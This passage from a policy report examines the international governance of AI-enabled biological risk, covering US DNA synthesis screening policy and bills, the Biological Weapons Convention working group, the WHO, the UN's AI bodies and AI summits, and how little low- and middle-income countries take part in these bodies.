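| Measure | Who has a duty | Who checks the suppliers |
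|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody, because it was voluntary | Nobody outside the company |
| 2024 framework | Recipients of federal life-science money | Suppliers attested to their own compliance |
| 2026 policy (NSTM-6) | Recipients of federal life-science money, and suppliers that want their business | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers |
| S. 3741, if enacted | Every supplier selling to US customers | Auditors and adversarial testers |

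The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", so it too would apply to sales in general, not just to federal grants. ChinaTalk names August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, as its sponsors and describes it as narrower than the Senate bill. Policy Soup's tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), listed the bill as being with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce at the start of September.

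Neither bill had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and try to enact the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends. NTI would give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules, have it review them every two years, and have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. On that schedule, the rules would appear in early 2028 at the earliest, a few months after the November policy takes full effect. An advantage of the delay is that Congress could extend a system that was already running.

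Congress seldom returns to a technical statute quickly, so the old objection that law is too rigid still has some force. ARI would put the duty to screen in the law and leave the technical details in guidance that officials can update. That seems right, but it gives the officials who write the guidance a lot of power. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, among the main policy challenges. Large suppliers know the most about screening and will naturally offer to help with the details, which could lead to standards that suit their own software and are expensive for new competitors to meet.

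### How many orders the policy covers

An estimate from 2024 put the federally funded share of US customers at about three-quarters. If each customer places the same number of orders, the share of orders that suppliers screen is:

75% + (25% × the share of other orders that suppliers choose to screen)

If suppliers did only the screening the policy requires, the second term would be zero and they would screen 75% of orders. If every supplier with federally funded customers instead screened all its customers, and these suppliers also handled an assumed 80% of the remaining orders, they would screen 75% + (25% × 80%) = 95%.

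The unscreened share is therefore between a twentieth and a quarter of orders, depending on a decision the White House has left to the companies. A law covering every supplier would in theory bring that share close to zero, though some suppliers would no doubt fail to comply.

But some customers place more orders than others. A drug company may buy far more DNA than a university laboratory. If private customers each placed three times as many orders, 100 customers would place 75 federally funded orders and 75 private ones. The two results would fall to 50% and 90%. To find the real coverage, an official has to ask suppliers for their order numbers, which the suppliers may regard as commercial secrets.

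Nearly all orders are harmless, so screening 95% of orders does not mean a 95% chance of stopping an attack. ChinaTalk points out that a system that works 99.9% of the time can still fail catastrophically because of one competent person. Targets that count companies have the same weakness. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). That target gives a supplier with ten customers the same weight as one with ten thousand.

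### Screening rules in other countries

The British government published screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in October 2024. The guidance is voluntary, so Britain's position is roughly the one the United States held between 2010 and 2024, though the British guidance accounts for newer technology.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, from December 2025, would go further than current American policy by legally requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, whether or not the research is publicly funded. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text before it becomes law, and they may change it. Smaller EU countries at least have a vote in the Council on the rules their laboratories would follow.

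Hopkins also examines an initiative in New Zealand. In a market that small, laboratories presumably buy much of their DNA from abroad, so conditions on imports or buyers would do more than obligations on domestic suppliers. Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act controls dangerous agents, but deciding who may hold a pathogen is different from checking who orders DNA. A government that relies on a law of this kind should find out whether it covers synthetic DNA that has not yet been used to make an agent.

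### Following rules written in Washington

American rules can affect suppliers in all these countries before their own governments act. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities will have to become an Adherent Supplier, and it may well decide that one system for all its customers is cheaper than two. Hopkins thinks access to the US market could spread screening around the world through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI being used* noted that Biden's AI order might have a similar effect, with scientists globally facing stricter vetting when they ordered DNA.

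This could work faster than a treaty, and suppliers would have a commercial reason to comply. But it reaches only companies that want American customers with federal funding. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and many of them may earn enough from domestic sales. ChinaTalk proposes that the United States and China discuss screening in their talks on AI, partly because neither country has a strong reason to oppose screening. An agreement with China would also give one foreign government some influence over the terms.

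NIST will decide which sequences are of concern and what counts as an adequate check on a customer. Foreign suppliers that sell to American laboratories, such as those in India or South Africa, will have to follow its decisions. Their governments can send comments but have no vote. Nobody has reported that the United States excluded these governments, but the effect on their companies is much the same as if it had.

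Scientists in poorer countries may notice the effects before their governments do. Mackelprang acknowledges that customers abroad may have very different documents to prove their legitimacy, and she wanted standards for checking customers to cover domestic orders first. Until the standards also cover international orders, a supplier that follows the American rules may take weeks to approve a Kenyan university's order for a viral gene for vaccine research if its reviewer has never heard of the university. An American laboratory would receive the same order in days. NIST could reduce this problem by asking research bodies in other regions which documents their scientists have.

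Other governments have a more formal route through international standards. Hopkins recommends aligning American policy with the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO published a standard on synthetic genes in 2024 that includes biosecurity screening, and countries that join the relevant committee can vote on revisions. But a country gains little from joining if it can't pay a specialist to attend, so richer members would have to help with the cost if they want poorer countries to have a say in the standard.

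India might also gain commercially from stricter rules. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that screening software needs regular updates as AI design improves, and that India could sell these updates cheaply to laboratories at home and across the Global South. India's drug companies have long experience of satisfying foreign inspectors. An Indian screener could make compliance much cheaper for a small supplier in a poorer country, but it would still need NIST's approval to serve customers who sell to American laboratories.

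## Working through international bodies

Governments with no vote on screening rules written in Washington have a say in several international bodies. But few of these bodies can make binding rules, and a government that takes a proposal to the wrong one can lose years. The table compares the six most relevant to AI and biology.

| Body | Mandate | Members | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Almost every country | By consensus, so any member can block a decision |
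| World Health Organization (WHO) | Public health, including guidance on research | Almost every country, but no longer the United States | Its assembly can vote but usually looks for consensus |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Evidence and discussion on non-military AI | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the dialogue | The panel writes reports, and the dialogue ends in a summary. Neither binds anyone. |
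| AI summits | Whatever the host puts on the agenda | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign |
| Network of government AI institutes | Methods for testing advanced AI | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Voluntary cooperation |
| US–China AI dialogue | AI risks and incidents | Two governments | Both must agree |

### What the Biological Weapons Convention covers

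The BWC already bans biological weapons designed with AI. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, explains that the treaty prohibits everything within its scope unless it is held for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers pathogens not yet discovered or designed. Members must also stop anyone from making such weapons on their territory, so national laws on DNA orders or AI models can help them meet their treaty duties.

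Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a binding protocol in the 1990s because the treaty has no inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Members are supposed to submit yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, but no inspector checks them. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie still credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. He may be right, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' practical drawbacks.

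In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the treaty in seven areas: international cooperation and assistance, scientific and technological developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for a member that suffers an attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. AI falls mainly under scientific and technological developments. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the Chair has since revised, encouraged members to watch "emerging and converging technologies" and share how they govern them. Under another measure, members would advise each other, on request, on national strategies for carrying out the treaty. This advice could help an official with little expertise at home, if the measure stays in the final text.

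### Decisions by consensus

The working group can adopt a text only if no member objects. Defenders of this rule usually argue that states are more likely to respect a text they have accepted, but it also lets a single state block a text that all the others support. Guthrie reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly support the draft report, and that Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

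The United States has held up parts of the text too. In August 2026 it was the only delegation that didn't join a consensus on wording about regional and gender representation among scientific experts. It also objected to letting the treaty's assistance fund accept money from donors that aren't BWC members, such as the EU. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not contribute.

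Recent talks on autonomous weapons show how much the decision rule matters. In a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, 163 states backed a call to negotiate a binding treaty. A month later, in November 2026, a conference that works by consensus agreed only to spend two years developing an "instrument", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It left open whether the instrument would be binding. A government could likewise use a General Assembly vote to show how much support its proposal on AI and biology has, but the vote wouldn't make objectors accept the proposal in the BWC.

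### The proposed science mechanism

The working group held its ninth and penultimate session on 17–21 August 2026. Its Chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses. He warned of a gap between what the technology can do and governments' collective ability to prevent its misuse. Delegates spent the week on the wording of the draft report, and AI hardly comes up again in Guthrie's account of the session.

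Some of that wording could still matter a great deal for AI, because the draft would give the BWC its first standing group of scientists to tell members what new technology can do. A large Review Group would discuss developments and report to members every year, with a compilation every five years for the Review Conference, where members make their main decisions. Delegates agreed on this schedule in August. A smaller Reporting Committee would have up to 25 experts, and temporary working groups could study a single subject, such as biological AI tools.

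Delegates have not settled whether decisions inside the mechanism will need consensus. If its reports needed consensus, an expert from one country could block a finding that AI had made a weapon easier to design. Some delegates would accept reports that set out each side's view where the experts disagree. This would suit AI well, because researchers disagree about how much it helps people design weapons, and a report that both sides could sign might contain almost nothing of substance.

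Temporary groups could also take too long to set up. Some delegations want only the Review Conference to be able to create one, which could mean a wait of five years. By then any question about a particular AI model would be out of date. Under a faster procedure in the draft, the mechanism's chair could propose a group, which would go ahead unless a member objected. This is better, but it still gives every member a veto.

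The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for an independent advisory body that can bring in extra experts as needed. Delegations agree that the experts should act as individuals, but governments would nominate them. The experts would declare conflicts of interest, and some delegates worry that nobody could punish a false declaration. Guthrie, who has sat on such committees, replies that experts take declarations seriously because a false one could ruin their reputation. This is probably truer of a university scientist than of someone whose career depends on the government that nominated them.

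### Access to technology and the right to refuse it

Article X of the BWC gives members a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. The two articles are in tension whenever the same item could be used for peaceful purposes or to make weapons.

Suppose a vaccine institute in Cuba wants to buy a benchtop synthesizer, and the exporting country refuses a licence. Cuba could argue that the refusal violates Article X and delays medical research. The exporter could reply that it must judge for itself whether the machine might end up in a weapons programme. No BWC body can decide who is right. Importing countries want a way to challenge such refusals, while exporting countries want to keep making the decision themselves. They have argued about this and the related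 question of trade sanctions for decades.

NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still deeply contested after the August session. On the last day, however, delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, after rewriting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had accepted. They also agreed on one of its two sub-paragraphs.

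India, which led the talks on this subject with Norway, proposed that members use a new advisory group to discuss their concerns about Article X. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, the small group that worked on the compromise had the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. The United States was not ready to accept the compromise when it reached the full meeting. Delegates then argued over whether the advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on international cooperation. The United States and Germany wanted "may", while Iran apparently wanted "will", which would make the report compulsory and give importing countries a regular official record of their complaints.

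The same argument will probably spread to AI. Managed access to biological AI tools and bans on sharing sensitive training data both restrict the exchange of technology, so a country whose scientists are refused a tool or data could complain under Article X. If a national strategy includes such measures, the country's diplomats will probably have to defend them in Geneva.

Exporters have the better case for keeping the final decision, because nobody can undo a transfer to a weapons programme and a body that works by consensus could hardly overrule them anyway. But importers have a stronger claim to be told why an application failed, get an answer by a fixed date and have a chance to offer extra safeguards. A government can promise these three things in its own strategy without waiting for BWC members to agree, and it would lose little by doing so, except in the few cases where its reasons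 come from secret intelligence.

### The final session and the 2027 Review Conference

The working group has no result yet. Its last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It had 60 days for substantive work over four years and has five left. Members will then set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference at their annual meeting on 14–16 December. The conference is due in 2027 and would decide what to do with the group's recommendations.

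By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, at least informally. The remaining work is harder than it looks from this figure. Meyer compared it to climbing in the Himalayas, where the last steps are the problem. Members can also abandon the agreed paragraphs if the report as a whole fails.

If the working group adopts its report, the 2027 conference could create the science mechanism. Meyer wants the text to be detailed enough for parts of it to take effect immediately, because otherwise members might have to wait for the next Review Conference in 2032. The mechanism's chair is also meant to draw up the list of experts before the conference, but there can't be a chair until the mechanism exists. A one-off arrangement for the first list would solve this.

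Verification will take longer. Delegates agree that the conference should set up a group open to all members to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagree about whether every measure must be legally binding. In February the United States wanted the group to concentrate on the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while some others wanted it to cover Article X as well. In August delegates accepted compromise wording on most of these points. The best likely outcome in 2027 is therefore the start of another discussion. Even a good inspection system would be of limited use against AI-enabled design, because inspectors can't find every computer that runs a design tool.

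Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode if members don't agree in December. The 2016 conference offers a more hopeful precedent. It could not agree on a programme of work, so it passed the task to the next annual meeting, which adopted one. But some members now want to limit what annual meetings can decide.

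Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as a forum for scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks. The Protocol has nothing like Article X, so members wouldn't have to balance scientific advice against access to technology. But the move would leave out technology access, which is what many poorer countries most want from the negotiations.

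### The World Health Organization

The WHO published its Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences in September 2022. This voluntary framework advises governments, research institutions, funders and others on preventing accidents and misuse in biology. It came out two months before ChatGPT, so it is unlikely to cover chatbots in detail.

The framework is still useful for AI because it defines biosecurity as protecting data, skills and information as well as biological agents. INHR/CNAS used this definition in their recommendations to governments and added the theft of model weights as an example. An official could do the same in the strategy instead of inventing new terms.

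The WHO's strongest power concerns outbreaks. The binding International Health Regulations require countries to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency, whatever its cause. This rule would cover an outbreak from a pathogen designed with AI, but not the discovery that an AI model can help design one.

The US withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect in January 2026, weakens the organisation particularly on AI-enabled biological risk, because so many leading AI companies are American. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith warns that without American leadership and money, the WHO may be poorly prepared to watch for new or modified pathogens.

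The WHO's members are also divided over access. Under the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return get a fair share of the vaccines and other benefits. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that a seventh meeting on the details ended without agreement in 2026. Developed countries want to allow anonymous use of the sequences, but developing countries object that they would then have no guarantee of getting the vaccines.

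Anonymous access is also hard to reconcile with proposals to control the data used to train biological AI tools. A government's health ministry could argue for anonymous downloads at the WHO while its security officials ask databases to check who their users are. The government should agree on one position before its officials negotiate at the WHO.

### The UN's AI bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and write a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The United States opposed the list of experts in February 2026, but the Assembly approved it by a vote. The Biological Weapons Convention makes decisions by consensus, so the same objection there would have blocked the list.

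Neither the panel nor the dialogue has a specific mandate on biology. The resolution that created them limits them to non-military AI, and its list of topics for the dialogue includes safe AI systems, human rights and open-source models but not biological risk. A government could still raise accidents or terrorism under the heading of safe systems. It would do better to ask the panel for a chapter on biological AI tools, which BWC diplomats could use while they have no science body of their own. State weapons programmes would probably fall outside the panel's remit.

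### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Biology received the most attention at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists regularly review the evidence on AI risks, including biological weapons.

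In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement naming the risk that an AI model could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign it. Sixteen AI companies also promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and they now do so with varying strictness in their frontier safety frameworks.

The main statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 covered access to AI, jobs and the environment, but not biological weapons. The United States and Britain didn't sign it. Safety was one of seven themes at the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Before that summit, Butchello, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, complained that biology still wasn't getting the attention it needed. He wanted governments and science funders to encourage developers to put safeguards into biological tools, and thought India was well placed to write rules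 early instead of adding them later.

His complaint concerns the agenda, so it doesn't prove that nobody discussed biology in New Delhi. But the change from Bletchley is clear. It has a worrying explanation and also a reasonable one, which is that many countries care more about getting access to AI than about risks from models built elsewhere. A proposal that combined help for their laboratories with biological safeguards might therefore have a better chance at the next summit than one about safeguards alone. Summits attract attention and signatures, but no permanent body checks afterwards what governments did.

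### The network of AI institutes

Government AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that reflects a narrower focus on how to test models.

The network would be a natural place to agree on biological tests, but the joint tests it published in 2024 and 2025 covered subjects such as languages, fraud and cybersecurity. The British and American institutes jointly examined biological capabilities when they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. They may prefer to keep such work between themselves because the questions and answers can be dangerous. The network could still agree on how to run a biological test and report the uncertainty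 in its results, without circulating the questions to every member. China isn't a member, so it would have to adopt any such standard separately.

### The United States and China

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Biology does not appear in the reported terms. The incident channel could presumably carry a warning about a biological threat, but neither government has publicly promised to use it that way.

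In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls the idea of an international agreement on AI and bioweapons disconnected from reality. He argues that negotiations can succeed only if the parties see the same threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, agree that they need to act on it, and limit the number of participants, because each extra one makes agreement harder. He thinks that China and Russia appear unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and that China might use negotiations to slow American progress.

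Lewis also doubts that anyone could enforce an agreement. The equipment for making biological weapons has so many peaceful uses that negotiators once considered restricting breweries. In his view, AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but not easier to use, and the weapons could still infect the attacker.

The September agreement suggests that China is more willing to talk than Lewis thought, though talking is far from agreeing to a treaty. His claim that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War. His point about verification is stronger, since BWC members have failed to agree on it for more than 20 years even though they already share a ban on biological weapons.

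Goldsmith, who starts from open-source AI, is more hopeful. The danger from open models is not confined to one country, and neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist uses one. He proposes that the United States improve its intelligence on biological threats and not rule out sharing some of it with China. He also wants to invite China to take part in common standards for checking the private development of harmful agents. ChinaTalk similarly suggests that the two governments discuss DNA screening.

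Lewis is probably right about a treaty, but his objections apply less strongly to these smaller steps. Each government can enforce screening on its own suppliers and would benefit from doing so even if the other cheated. Intelligence is harder to share, because a warning can reveal how a government got the information. Screening therefore looks like the best first subject for the dialogue, followed by an agreement on which biological incidents to report through the new channel.

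Talks between two governments exclude all other governments, and Lewis would also keep the UN and non-governmental groups out of the start of any negotiation. That might well speed up a deal on incidents. But for standards that laboratories everywhere would have to follow, other governments would need a chance to comment before the two powers settled the text.

### Unofficial forums

Experts can often discuss subjects that their governments won't. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, which first met in 2024, brings together more than 25 industry leaders and biosecurity experts. Its members include people from Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University in China and Redeemer's University in Nigeria. One working group deals with biological design tools and another with risk assessment and future developments. The forum publishes statements and regular reviews of new capabilities, which could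 help a ministry that has no AI specialists.

The INHR/CNAS dialogue produced 20 recommendations in December 2025, which INHR put before the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Organisations from China, India, Russia and the United States endorsed them. Under the recommendations, governments would name an official contact for AI and biology, share information about threats and consider giving BWC members expert support on AI. Participants acted as individuals, so the Chinese and Russian endorsers don't speak for their governments. Diplomats can still use the wording, which experts from rival countries have already accepted.

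The two forums are not independent, because Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Concordia AI, Sentinel Bio, the United Services Institution of India and IBBIS all appear in both.

Unofficial texts reach diplomats through non-governmental groups, which can attend BWC meetings and brief delegates, and through UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which brings scientists and diplomats together. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes talks that ranged from scientific advice to practical tools. In November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture. Because outsiders have no vote, a member government has to adopt their idea, put it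 in a working paper or propose it as wording, and then persuade every other member to accept it.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, show that a text written by experts can become a subject of negotiation between governments. Experts from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins worked on them with an international network of science academies. By October 2025, the working group's draft report included language welcoming them as a useful model. In August 2026, the United States proposed deleting the reference, even though Americans had helped to write the guidelines. Iran suggested that the group only "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

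The influence of such texts is easy to overrate. INHR/CNAS's call for scientific support on AI resembles the mechanism now in the BWC draft, but BWC members decided in 2022 to develop that mechanism, before the dialogue's group on AI and biology existed. A group that wants to change the result should probably offer a sympathetic delegation a few words for one disputed paragraph, well before the meeting.

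### Where to take a proposal

The table lists the best body for each of five tasks. Where that body can't yet do the work, the last column gives a step a government could take in the meantime.

| Task | Best-placed body | Why | What is missing, and what to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Network of AI institutes, for tests of AI models | Its members already test models and can agree on methods without a treaty. | China and most other countries are not members. Publish the methods so that they can use them too. |
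| Scientific advice | BWC, through the proposed science mechanism | Its experts would report directly to the governments bound by the ban. | The mechanism needs approval in 2027. Ask the UN's AI panel to cover biological tools. |
| Verification | BWC | It is the only body here whose members are discussing how to verify a ban on biological weapons. | No system exists, and the next step is only a discussion group. Submit complete yearly declarations and invite voluntary visits. |
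| Incident reporting | WHO, for outbreaks | Countries already have a binding duty to report them. | No comparable duty covers dangerous findings about AI models. Name a national contact and agree on direct warnings with partner governments. |
| Assistance | WHO for outbreaks, BWC for building up biosecurity | The WHO can help in a health emergency now, and Article X gives BWC members a basis for asking for equipment and training. | BWC members still disagree about who may pay into the assistance fund. Arrange help directly between governments. |

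## Giving low- and middle-income countries a part

Low- and middle-income countries, meaning those below the World Bank's high-income line, have formal rights in the largest international bodies. UNIDIR (2026) counts 189 member states in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Most of these are low- or middle-income, and the consensus rule lets any of them block a decision. But a government can use these rights only if it can send someone to the meeting who knows the subject and has instructions from home.

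### The study of 141 countries

NTI found that no national AI strategy in the Global South dealt with biosecurity. Only 27% of the 141 countries it assessed had a strategy, so the finding covers about 38 strategies. NTI's summary gives no date, list of countries or method, so readers can't tell whether a single sentence on biological weapons would have counted as dealing with biosecurity. The figures almost certainly predate February 2025, because the summary recommends lobbying at the Paris AI summit held that month.

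"Global South" is a loose term, and other authors define it differently. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) count more than 130 countries and exclude China and Singapore.

The zero is also less bad than it sounds, because countries can set rules on biology outside an AI strategy. A country without a strategy may still have a good law on laboratories. NTI adds that richer countries mostly promise reporting requirements and risk assessments, if their strategies mention biosecurity at all, and that most of these strategies leave out small specialised models. The bigger difference is that several rich countries have institutes and specialists working on the problem, whatever their strategies contain.

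### African Union and ASEAN policies

The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the strategy's four categories of risk: environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' water use; system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection; structural risks, such as unemployment; and threats to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. None of the four is about biological harm, an omission NTI had also found in the draft strategy.

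Dozens of African experts contributed to the strategy, and its categories reflect what people on the continent have lived through, such as pollution from foreign-owned mines and oil companies. The omission may therefore be a choice of priorities more than an oversight. The strategy isn't binding, so the Union could cover biology in separate guidance without amending it.

By July 2025, 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy, according to Okolo and Raji. That is 24% of the African Union's members, close to the 27% NTI reports for the Global South, although the African figure includes drafts.

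ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. NTI found nothing on biosecurity in the original guide. *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Singapore research school RSIS, found that rules for AI and for the life sciences still often operate separately. It recommends that ASEAN work through its existing bodies, agree on common transparency principles and train people in member states that lack expertise. This seems realistic because the members are too unequal for one detailed rulebook, since Singapore has its own AI institute while some of its neighbours have few people who could understand a technical evaluation.

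### Who turns up

Most international AI initiatives have few members from poorer countries. Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) cites a UN report which found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven prominent AI governance initiatives it examined. Kenya was the only one of the ten founding members of the network of government AI institutes that was not a high-income country. The UN's scientific panel on AI helps by requiring one of its two co-chairs to come from a developing country.

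The BWC is far more open, but attendance is still uneven. UNODA's *Provisional list of participants* (2025) names the delegates to the December 2025 annual meeting. Among members alphabetically from Afghanistan to Jamaica, nearly half of the low- and middle-income countries are missing, compared with about a quarter of the high-income ones. The missing countries include Belize, Benin, Bolivia, Botswana, Burundi and Cambodia. The list was provisional, so some may have registered late.

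Among the countries that did register, the median delegation had three people in both groups. Brazil sent 17 delegates, from its health, agriculture, science and defence ministries among others, while France sent 12 and Denmark sent two, one of them an intern. The delegates' work during the rest of the year probably matters more than their number. Italy's four all came from a mission that works on disarmament, whereas Ethiopia's three came from one that deals with the UN in Geneva and every other international organisation in Switzerland.

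Older figures on disarmament in general show a wider gap. *Patterns in participation* (2016), by the British non-profit Article 36, covers 13 disarmament forums between 2010 and 2014, including the BWC. Lower-income countries were less likely to attend, speak or hold formal roles, and they sent smaller delegations. Article 36 found that 31% of high-income countries spoke at a UN working group on nuclear disarmament, compared with 25% of upper-middle-income, 21% of lower-middle-income and 9% of low-income countries. These percentages come from nuclear talks and may not apply to biology.

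These figures suggest that the poorest countries are most often missing. Middle-income countries can be very influential. At the BWC session of August 2026, CBW Events reports, a Brazilian chaired the meeting, and India, Peru, South Africa and Pakistan led or jointly led four of the five small groups that negotiated the difficult passages. A target for "developing countries" could therefore be met even if low-income countries did not attend.

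Authorship is harder to measure. *Artificial intelligence for health security in Africa*, by Standley, Breugelmans and colleagues, has 18 authors, nine of whom list an affiliation with CEPI, a vaccine coalition headquartered in Oslo. Abungu and Iradukunda wrote their paper with three colleagues for a Canadian think tank. Only one of the five was at an African university, although Abungu also coordinates an African research programme. These are only two examples, and an employer's address reveals little about an author's perspective. Location does matter to a ministry in Accra or Lusaka, though, because an expert in Cambridge or Washington isn't nearby when the minister needs advice.

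### How countries come to be absent

The shortage usually has domestic causes. Abungu and colleagues write that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up much of Global South governments' attention and resources, leaving little for new technologies. A health ministry with only one epidemiologist will assign that person to cholera. Officials may also see AI-designed pathogens as futuristic, and no outbreak so far has involved one.

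Most of these governments also have no large AI company to regulate, so they lack the usual reason to hire people who understand AI models. People with those skills often move abroad, and Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent does. Fudan University sorts Global South countries into four types of AI governance and attributes the differences mainly to capability, because capability limits which policies a government can realistically choose.

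Meeting organisers invite specialists they know, so a government without a specialist gets fewer invitations, and its officials don't gain the experience that would lead to more. Organisers can break this cycle. CEPI's *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* describes a meeting at the 2025 Munich Security Conference that included "rising biosecurity leaders from the Global South". That was useful, but a meeting alongside a conference in Germany is consultation at most. Organisers also invite different professions to different meetings. Think Global Health complains that the global health community is largely absent from the forums shaping biosecurity. This matters in a poor country, where the health ministry may be the only one with any biologists.

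Visa rules can exclude invited participants from meetings even if the organisers want them there. Delegates from most African countries need a visa for Geneva, unlike delegates from Denmark. In 2019, Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in Vancouver.

Language is a smaller obstacle, but it affects every stage. The UN interprets formal meetings into six languages, while small informal groups usually work in English. Research also favors English. Manlangit and colleagues, whose team was partly in Asia, examined American and British rules because the English sources were easier to access. Readers of other languages can also help clarify English texts. In August, BWC delegates noticed that "biannually" in an earlier agreement could mean twice a year or every two years. They resolved the ambiguity by checking the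 other five language versions, which all clearly meant every two years.

Delegations that get to the meeting can still be too small to follow all of it. Five small groups met in parallel on the third day of the August session, and several delegations had only one person available most of the time. One person could follow only one of the five groups. Colleagues at home couldn't follow the others, because the UN streams the public sessions online but the small groups met behind closed doors.

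### What absence costs

COVID-19 is the best available guide to what happens when poorer countries get less help in an outbreak. Hurst, Kimber and Manlangit (2024), in *Improving Practices in Biosecurity Investment*, report that by November 2023 about 80% of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with about 34% in low-income countries. They also cite disease models in which this inequality protects rich countries better at first but leads to more infections and deaths there in the long run, because the virus keeps circulating elsewhere and has more chances to evolve resistance to the vaccine. The same reasoning would apply to an engineered pathogen that spreads easily, but not to a toxin or an agent like anthrax, which hardly spreads between people.

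Rules can also fail because the people who write them don't know local conditions. Ghana did not fully adopt the WHO's COVID-19 protocols, according to Hurst and colleagues. Its government judged that hunger was a greater threat to vulnerable people than the virus, so it kept urban markets open with strict hygiene controls. A Ghanaian involved in drafting the WHO's advice could have raised this concern earlier.

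Weak rules in one country may also attract business from another. If the United States and the EU both required DNA suppliers to screen every order, a supplier that objected could in theory move to a country without such a rule. It would still need chemicals, reliable couriers and customers willing to import, so it seems unlikely that many would move. However, an attacker would need only one careless supplier, and benchtop DNA synthesizers make a factory's location matter less.

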